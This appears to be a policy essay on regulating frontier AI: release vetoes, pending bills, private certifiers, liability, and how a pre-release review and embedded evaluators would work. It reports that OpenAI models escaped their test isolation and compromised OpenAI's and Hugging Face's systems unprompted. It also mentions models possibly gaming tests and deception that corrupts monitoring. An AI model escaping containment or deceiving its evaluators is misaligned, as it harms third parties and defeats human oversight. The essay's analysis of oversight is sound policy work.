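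His proposals do less to limit the power of AI companies. He worries that they could capture the state, as some large companies have done before, and refers readers to his ideas on regulation. But the veto he proposes there covers four risks, none of which is concentrated power. He also recommends bodies like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, but a body that a company sets up for itself is a weak safeguard against that company. Competition law might do more, but he doesn't discuss it.

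Amodei has since asked for a stronger veto. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
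- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit:** developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the industry as a whole would advance more slowly.

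Under these principles, the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public." Rules that apply only at release don't cover internal use, when a model could already escape or speed up AI research. But the phrase is vaguer than the four risks in the June proposal. A regulator could try to stretch it to cover layoffs, although the principles deal with safety, security and the pace of research.

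Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that the government can use it without making contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. This weakens the claim that questions about the listed dangers have clear answers. Testers can count the computers a model breaks into, but someone still has to decide whether that count, given the company's monitoring, amounts to an unacceptable risk. A narrow test leaves officials fewer of these judgments to make and gives judges more evidence for reviewing them.

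Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, also estimated that applying the waiting period to every improvement in AI models from January 2027 would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months in its median forecast. A rule written to prevent a catastrophe would also give office workers a little more time, because the skills a model needs for AI research overlap with those it needs for other office jobs.

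A narrow federal veto could also coexist with other laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A state could still regulate companion chatbots for teenagers, and a family could still sue over one.

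### Who could block a release

Other narrow proposals differ on who should have the final word, and some give it to no one. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes requiring models to pass a review before release. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, or a private verifier licensed by the government. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private verifiers might be harder for politicians to influence, but the developers would pay them.

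Sexton argues that the US government already has a veto and uses it without rules. In June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after another company found a way around its safeguards. Officials later lifted the controls without explaining what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, got very different treatment. If Sexton is right, a statute listing the grounds for a veto would restrain the government as well as the companies.

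According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would give the government a veto over dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated a draft SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee testing and leave stronger state laws in place.

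The Senate talks between Cruz and Klobuchar, which also involved Majority Leader John Thune, were about a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Unlike the three bills above, it would override state AI laws. Cruz described the risks as biological or nuclear. Anthropic's list does not include nuclear weapons, so even supporters of a narrow test would have to argue over which risks it should cover. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled.

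Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States lead a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers and can expel them from the business. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before deployment. Rubio-Licht mentions no power to refuse a model and warns that evaluations without such leverage would be symbolic. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, which would at least make participation a condition of release.

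Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for catastrophic risk, and government and private testers would check models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide as saying that the means of enforcement still had to be worked out. The framework deals with worker training and children's use of AI in separate provisions, much as Amodei would.

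*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author or organization, proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies. The examiners would check safeguards against a government hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but would have no say over business decisions. Military AI would need independent testing before deployment. The document does not explicitly give anyone the power to block the release of a commercial model.

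| Proposal | Who could block a release | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A government agency, perhaps only through a court, after a listed violation | Company proposal; Amodei asked for broader blocking powers in November |
| Hassabis's standards body | No one specified in Rubio-Licht's account | Under discussion among companies in September |
| Third Way's plan | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Think tank proposal |
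| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Talks stalled in late September |
| Cantwell's framework | Undecided | Principles without bill text |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No one, for commercial models | Unsigned outline |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government | Introduced in July, since revised |
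| MONITOR Act | The federal government, whose approval developers would need | Introduced by early December |

### Companies that propose their own regulation

Several of these plans come from companies that would have to obey them. Those companies have a reason to prefer a narrow test, because it wouldn't keep their products from replacing workers.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to Amodei's role in particular. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market listing. He also argued that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while Anthropic's invited monitors had no such penalties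 behind them.

Amodei's November principles partly address the point about penalties, since they would let the government block a model. Anthropic has also slowed its own work without waiting for a law. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These steps are some evidence that Amodei means what he says. But Anthropic can reverse them at any time, which supports Karpf's argument for rules that don't depend on a company's goodwill.

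Groups outside the industry also want federal law to address catastrophic risk first. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to senators, signed with 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. The signatories asked for mandatory safety standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They called these demands a minimum and did not specifically ask for a veto over releases.

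The letter differs from Anthropic's plan on who sets the standard. The signatories want the government to set it. Anthropic would have each developer write its own safety framework, and one option in the plan would stop the agency from using its own judgment of the risk. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason for legislators to reject that option or at least rewrite it, but it doesn't make a narrow test wrong.

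### If the economic policy never arrives

Supporters of a broad test can reply that nobody has promised the taxes and income support that are supposed to make a narrow test fair. In the example above, workers lose $6 billion a year unless Congress passes the tax, and employers can spend some of their $10 billion gain lobbying against it.

Amodei supplies much of the evidence for this reply. He writes that AI could change completely in the years it can take Congress to act, and that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He concludes that governments should hurry. Someone who doubts they will could accept everything he says about the danger and conclude instead that the model's release should be delayed.

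Defenders of the narrow test can answer that the same Congress would have to pass a broad veto, and that members willing to stop a popular product over jobs should be willing to pay for wage insurance. This answer is only partly convincing, because Congress would have to pass a broad veto only once, and officials could then bargain for workers before every release. Still, refusing to approve a new model would not stop employers from cutting staff with the models they already had.

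Separate policy is the better remedy for job losses, but it may come too late. Congress could reduce that risk by putting wage insurance in the same bill as a narrow veto, with payments that start automatically if, say, unemployment among office workers rises by two percentage points. Legislators would vote on the aid before the next models came out, and no reviewer would have to forecast layoffs. A later Congress could still cut the payments, but it would be taking them from people who were counting on them.

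Anthropic published its economic proposals separately from its safety framework, so legislators could adopt the veto and ignore the rest. Cantwell's framework includes money for worker training alongside the safety tests, but an aide to her committee told Roll Call that the package could become more than one bill.

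## The case against prior approval

Opponents of any approval requirement think a government reviewer would be checking the wrong thing, even if the review covered only a short list of catastrophes. They argue that a model is a tool, and that the harm it does depends on who uses it and where. For example, a hospital's technicians can protect it by running a program that searches its network for weak points, but an extortionist could use the same program to endanger patients. A reviewer can't tell from the program alone which will happen.

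A reviewer couldn't approve a frontier model for one stated use, the way regulators approve a drug, because its developer sells the same model to accountants, novelists and chemists. The reviewer would have to judge it for every use, or approve only a list of uses and lose much of the value of a general-purpose tool.

This objection is much stronger against a broad test than a narrow one. Testers can examine a model to see whether it would help someone make a pathogen, but they can't tell from the model alone whether it would cause layoffs.

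Models also keep changing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) noted that developers were already updating their models almost weekly, and that future models might learn continuously. If a developer shipped an update every week and each review took a month, about four updates would be under review at any time. A law could exempt small updates, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

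Ball, a policy researcher who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, doubts that a central regulator could limit itself to safety. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI. They could press the regulator to slow it down, for instance by demanding that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly. An economic safety test would instead invite every threatened profession to argue its case before the reviewer.

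### What a delay would hold up

In May 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Daniel Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, had said that the administration was studying an order to make developers prove advanced models safe before release, much as drug companies must. Castro replied that a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a drug, and that US law punishes fraud and defamation afterward instead of requiring permission to publish. He also expected politics to influence approvals.

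Castro pointed out that developers often build new models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Congress could give AI reviewers much less time, such as 30 days, but even a short delay can be expensive. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, which discloses that OpenAI is his future employer, Ball wrote that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If every competitor had to wait equally long, though, developers would still get those profitable months, only later.

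A delay also keeps the model from people who would use it to defend against attacks. Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026) said that trusted defenders need new models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers. An approval rule could meet this need by letting utilities, banks and hospitals use a model during the review.

Ball dislikes that solution because he thinks AI is more likely to turn out badly if only a few groups have the best models. He expects those groups to be the ones that already hold power, including the federal government. He also thinks developers can improve their safeguards only by watching how large numbers of people use their models. That works well for fixing a safeguard that wrongly blocks a chemistry student, but it is too dangerous a way to find out that one lets a terrorist through.

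Castro would rather put the effort into testing and defense. He wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models and develop safeguards for specific risks, while companies keep submitting their models voluntarily, as most major developers already do. He also wants much better cybersecurity, because criminals already break into badly maintained systems without advanced AI.

This plan is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, since a hospital can patch its software. It is less convincing for new pathogens, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software fix. Voluntary testing is also least effective when it is most needed, since the company with the weapons problem, two weeks from launch, could withhold its model from CAISI or submit it and then ignore the result.

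### Leaving it to the courts

Most malicious uses of AI are already crimes, so one alternative to approval is to prosecute the people who commit them. Ball supports this but doesn't think it is enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, but the developer would have little reason to make the next 10,000 harder. Taxpayers would bear the cost of a problem the developer was better placed to prevent.

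Victims could instead sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that makes people pay for wrongful injuries. In a negligence case, they would have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care. This has an advantage over approval because courts respond to harms that have already happened, so nobody has to predict them.

Ball nevertheless considers tort a poor way to govern the development of frontier models. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so courts set few precedents. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first safety standards, and the order of accidents would determine which standards came first. He reports that victims receive only about half of what tort defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. When a Chinese startup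 built an agent called Manus on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Ball saw Anthropic as the easiest target for any lawsuit, however small its share of the blame.

He compares developers to telephone and electricity companies, which victims generally can't sue over a customer's crimes. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer can train its model to recognize and refuse many harmful requests, while an electricity company can't tell whether a customer is using its power to commit fraud.

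### Ball's private certifiers

Ball's own proposal would replace many of these lawsuits with private oversight that developers join by choice:

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each certifier publishes standards for safety and security. A developer that wants a certificate picks a certifier, meets its standards and accepts an audit every year.
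3. In return, the developer gets a safe harbor, meaning that people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models can't sue it in tort.
4. The developer loses this protection if its certifier withdraws the certificate, or if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The commission regularly audits the certifiers, and can cancel the license of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring a client's violations.

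The safe harbor wouldn't cover claims that a model escaped from the developer's own systems and hurt someone, or claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws. The standards would deal mainly with physical injury and property loss. The scheme wouldn't cover effects on jobs or political power, although Ball wants developers to share data on how people use their models so economists can study the labor market.

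Certifiers that compete for clients have an obvious reason to be lenient. Ball's main safeguard, which he calls a blunt instrument, is that when a certifier loses its license, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. A careful company should therefore avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster caused by another client's model could leave it unprotected too.

The threat of canceling a certifier's license may be too blunt to use. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five chose the same certifier, canceling its license would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to cancel it. If each chose a different certifier, a cancellation would hurt no other frontier developer, and the pressure to avoid lax certifiers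 would mostly disappear. The threat works best with two or three developers per certifier, but nothing in the scheme would keep the market that way.

Under this scheme, the company with the weapons problem could launch with or without a certificate. If it was certified and launched knowing about the weakness, its victims could argue that it had been reckless and had lost its protection. If it had tested the model properly but missed the weakness, they couldn't win tort damages from it.

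By June 2026, Ball was open to stronger versions, including one requiring the largest developers to have certificates to operate. He acknowledged that certifiers would initially check mostly whether a company followed its own safety plan, because nobody yet knows how to write an excellent one.

### OpenAI's plan for testing without a veto

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a larger role for the government in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI would test what the models could do and how well their safeguards worked, then recommend changes. But its job would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

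This is a participation gate, in the terms used earlier. CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan goes through OpenAI's text provision by provision and concludes that "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory." She points out that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. A draft House bill implied a CAISI budget of about $100 million a year, and she expects the agency to struggle to hire experts whom AI companies can pay more. A surge of new models could then overwhelm the evaluators when the government most needed to know what the models could do.

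She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This seems like a clear improvement, as long as the law allows only one extension. If CAISI could keep extending its own deadline, it would have a veto that Congress never voted for.

OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place. Khan also worries that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones had any effect. She grants that denying any single official the power to stop a release is valuable in a free society, but she worries about the worst cases, where publishing a warning doesn't stop the launch and a later lawsuit doesn't undo the damage.

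In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) went further. It called for mandatory national rules before Congress adjourned, and for governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. The company also endorsed SB 813, a California bill to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks. The bill resembles the first step of Ball's scheme.

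### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) combined several of these ideas in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House in July as H.R. 9925. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by computing power and money, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
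| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments, by the time of launch; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
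| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier has a harder job, because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that measure, a verifier that expected a model to bring $20 billion in benefits could accept a 1% chance of it causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion.

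A very large developer has 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations in writing. The bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them, although it lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write rules on when a company must make corrections. No developer has to wait for a favorable report before launching.

The government could still stop a launch in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

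Unlike a pass gate, this power puts the burden of proof on the government. It may also be broader than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model with a serious weakness presents such a risk today, even if no attack is near. The company with the weapons problem might therefore receive an order before launch, if someone told the Secretary in time.

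Lehane told lawmakers in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, although OpenAI had already asked Congress for yearly audits in its June blueprint.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which is now one of the three veto bills described earlier. Unlike the revision, the July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, while preserving their laws to protect children.

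### Losses that no one can repay

Anyone who would let developers release models without approval has to explain what happens when the harm is too large for a court to remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could have as little as $51 million in revenue over three years. The bill, like the Illinois one, counts property damage as catastrophic starting at $1 billion. Such a company might owe its victims about 20 times its revenue over those three years. Its investors' money and its insurance might cover part of the damages, but insurance policies have limits, and compensation cannot undo deaths.

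The threat of a lawsuit already deters a company less once the damage exceeds what it can pay, and several of these plans would weaken that threat further. Ball's safe harbor blocks many lawsuits over misuse. The FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to lawsuits but protects verifiers from claims over a catastrophe, except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. A verifier that missed a danger could lose its license, but the people harmed would usually get no compensation from it.

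In April, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill, SB 3444, would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI's June blueprint rejected "blanket safe harbors." The two positions may be compatible, since the Illinois protection came with conditions, but they leave unclear what a careful developer would owe after a catastrophe.

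Ball suggests that his safe harbor could end above a certain number of deaths or, say, $500 million in property damage. Victims of the worst disasters could then sue, but those are the cases in which a developer is least likely to be able to pay.

Courts are much better suited to harms that are common and small enough for a company to afford, such as bad financial advice or a faulty program. Developers learn something from each case, and the victims can get their money back. Courts are no substitute for an economic safety test, since workers who are lawfully laid off have no claim against the developer.

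For the catastrophic cases, Lehane himself wrote in July that CAISI could help prevent harm in advance "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward." The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most serious attempt to do that without prior approval, but someone has to notice the danger and persuade the Secretary before the harm occurs. An order also can't recall weights the developer has already published.

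## How a review before release would work, step by step

A required review before release would check the model while the developer still controls every copy. No American or European law yet sets out such a review from start to finish. A legislature that wanted one would have to assemble it from existing bills, the practices of AI companies, and the way governments regulate drugs, aircraft and banks.

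Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and wants to start selling it on June 1. The country has a pass gate with a narrow test, so the developer needs a favorable decision first.

### Which models, and from what moment

The developer first has to find out whether the law covers Heron. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but is only a proxy for danger, while a capability threshold can't be applied until someone has tested the model.

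OpenAI already uses a capability threshold for its own decisions. In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Legislators could combine the two thresholds, using computing power to decide who must give notice and an early capability test to decide how thorough the review should be.

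The timing matters more, because S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. That definition would not cover use by the developer's own staff, who could have been using Heron since February to write code and help train the next model.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that waiting until release to test a model is a mistake. Testing before sale makes sense for toys and cars because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm before release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts against its developer's wishes.

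During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the controls meant to isolate them, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the full danger, and outside evaluators would need to do the same. A review could therefore cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent, unless the law also set rules for containing the model during tests.

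Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that companies have often not applied safeguards to internal use (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

OpenAI's own rules now apply earlier than S. 2938 would. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has also required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI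 itself decides whether it has met these rules.

Requiring approval only for release could also make internal use more attractive. If the reviewer holds up Heron for six months, the developer can use it for research during that time while competitors and the public have nothing comparable. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a wide gap between internal and public models concentrates power and leaves society less time to react.

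Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) proposes closing the gap by letting AI companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. The developer would then gain nothing by keeping Heron to itself, but it would have a strong reason to release Heron early, since every month of waiting would slow its research as well as its sales. The rule would therefore work better with a pass gate. It would also need an exception for safety testing, because testers have to run Heron to find out what it does.

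A simpler design would use two checks. A short check covering theft, sabotage and escape would come before most of the staff could use Heron or anyone could use it to build another model. The full review would come before release. The earlier check would be harder to enforce, because officials can see when a product goes on sale but not when a team of engineers starts using a new model.

### What the developer hands over

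On March 1, the developer gives notice and delivers its evidence: test results, a description of the training, a list of safeguards, and a record of anything that went wrong during staff use. A developer that can choose what to include may leave out the worst results. Officials could demand the model itself, as S. 2938 would allow, but it could then be stolen from the government as well as from the developer.

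*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. It suggests secure environments where evaluators can run tests without taking anything away and the company can't see which questions they ask.

The developer also submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. For Heron, the main claim might be that no customer could use it to shut down a hospital. The developer would support this by showing that Heron refuses requests to help with such an attack, that a separate filter blocks any requests Heron doesn't refuse, and that staff who monitor accounts would catch anything the filter missed.

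The evaluators look for weaknesses that all three layers share. Suppose each layer misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, such as those split into innocent-looking pieces, one in ten gets through. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

The stated use is another weak point, because people will use Heron for things its developer never mentioned. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk managers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, but that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The reviewer could supply its own list and state in advance which results would count as failure, so that the two sides don't argue about the criteria after seeing the results.

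OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She adds that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. A reviewer could therefore trust the hospital argument more than an argument that Heron would never act against its developer.

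### How deeply the evaluators look

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels," which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Their auditors would check a company's safety claims and practices but would not have a veto. A reviewer with a veto could use the same scale.

| Level | Usual length | What evaluators can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
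| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an ordinary software connection, its visible reasoning, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, full safety documents, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
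| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered Level 3 at least very difficult and Level 4 not yet feasible.

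The sample conclusion for Level 1 is that in three weeks of testing, the auditors "found no evidence" that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is weak evidence for passing a pass gate, which requires the developer to show that the model is acceptably safe. At Level 2, evaluators would repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether the model they tested was the one going on sale.

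Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A $1 million audit would cost a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI a thousandth of that budget, but a law with a 30-day deadline would in practice limit evaluators to Level 1, even if it called for more. Evaluators could reach Level 2 before June only by starting while Heron was still in training, which is another reason to require early notice.

They would also need to review systems other than Heron, because the company may have a version with weaker safeguards for one large customer or an internal version with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit covers the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

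### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

If the developer hires Heron's evaluators, they will have an incentive to please the developer so that they are hired again next year. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

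Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each top company. Even $10 million could pay for several Level 2 audits. Evaluators would also rotate so that none works with one company for too long.

The fund's management is the weak point. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, but they also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to get the fund started. A legislature could replace the voluntary contributions with a levy, so that a company unhappy with its evaluators couldn't threaten to stop paying.

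Random assignment would go further, because neither the developer nor the fund would pick the evaluator. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a version of this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from. If only two teams in a country can test whether Heron could take over a power grid, choosing one at random would do little to make either more independent.

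The shortage of experts also makes it harder to set cooling-off periods, the time people must wait before moving between a company and its evaluator. A long wait would prevent an evaluator from going easy on a future employer, but it could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who had no such ties and held no shares in the company.

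Governments could also let the developer's own engineers do some of the checking, as the United States does when it certifies airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes employees of companies like Boeing to approve much of the work on its behalf, because it would otherwise need far more engineers.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows where this can fail. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, then made it much more powerful late in development. Some of the responsible FAA officials didn't know how powerful it had become. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In AI, a developer's staff can handle routine checks, but any change to a dangerous capability or its safeguards should go back to an outside reviewer. If the evaluators had finished testing Heron and the developer then gave it the ability to run programs unattended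 overnight, the developer would have to tell them, and they would have to test Heron again.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2026, and the terms show what evaluators can get without a law. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since large banks have government examiners working among their staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR would get access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that METR had been free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up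 other developers, which is a plausible reason, and METR was able to tell readers that evidence was missing. But readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in November.

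Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior like deception. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, approves each person Transluce sends, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

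Transluce can report what OpenAI refused to show it, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. An unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require that the government also receive such a report, so that the people making the decision can see the evidence while the company's trade secrets stay out of public view.

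Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

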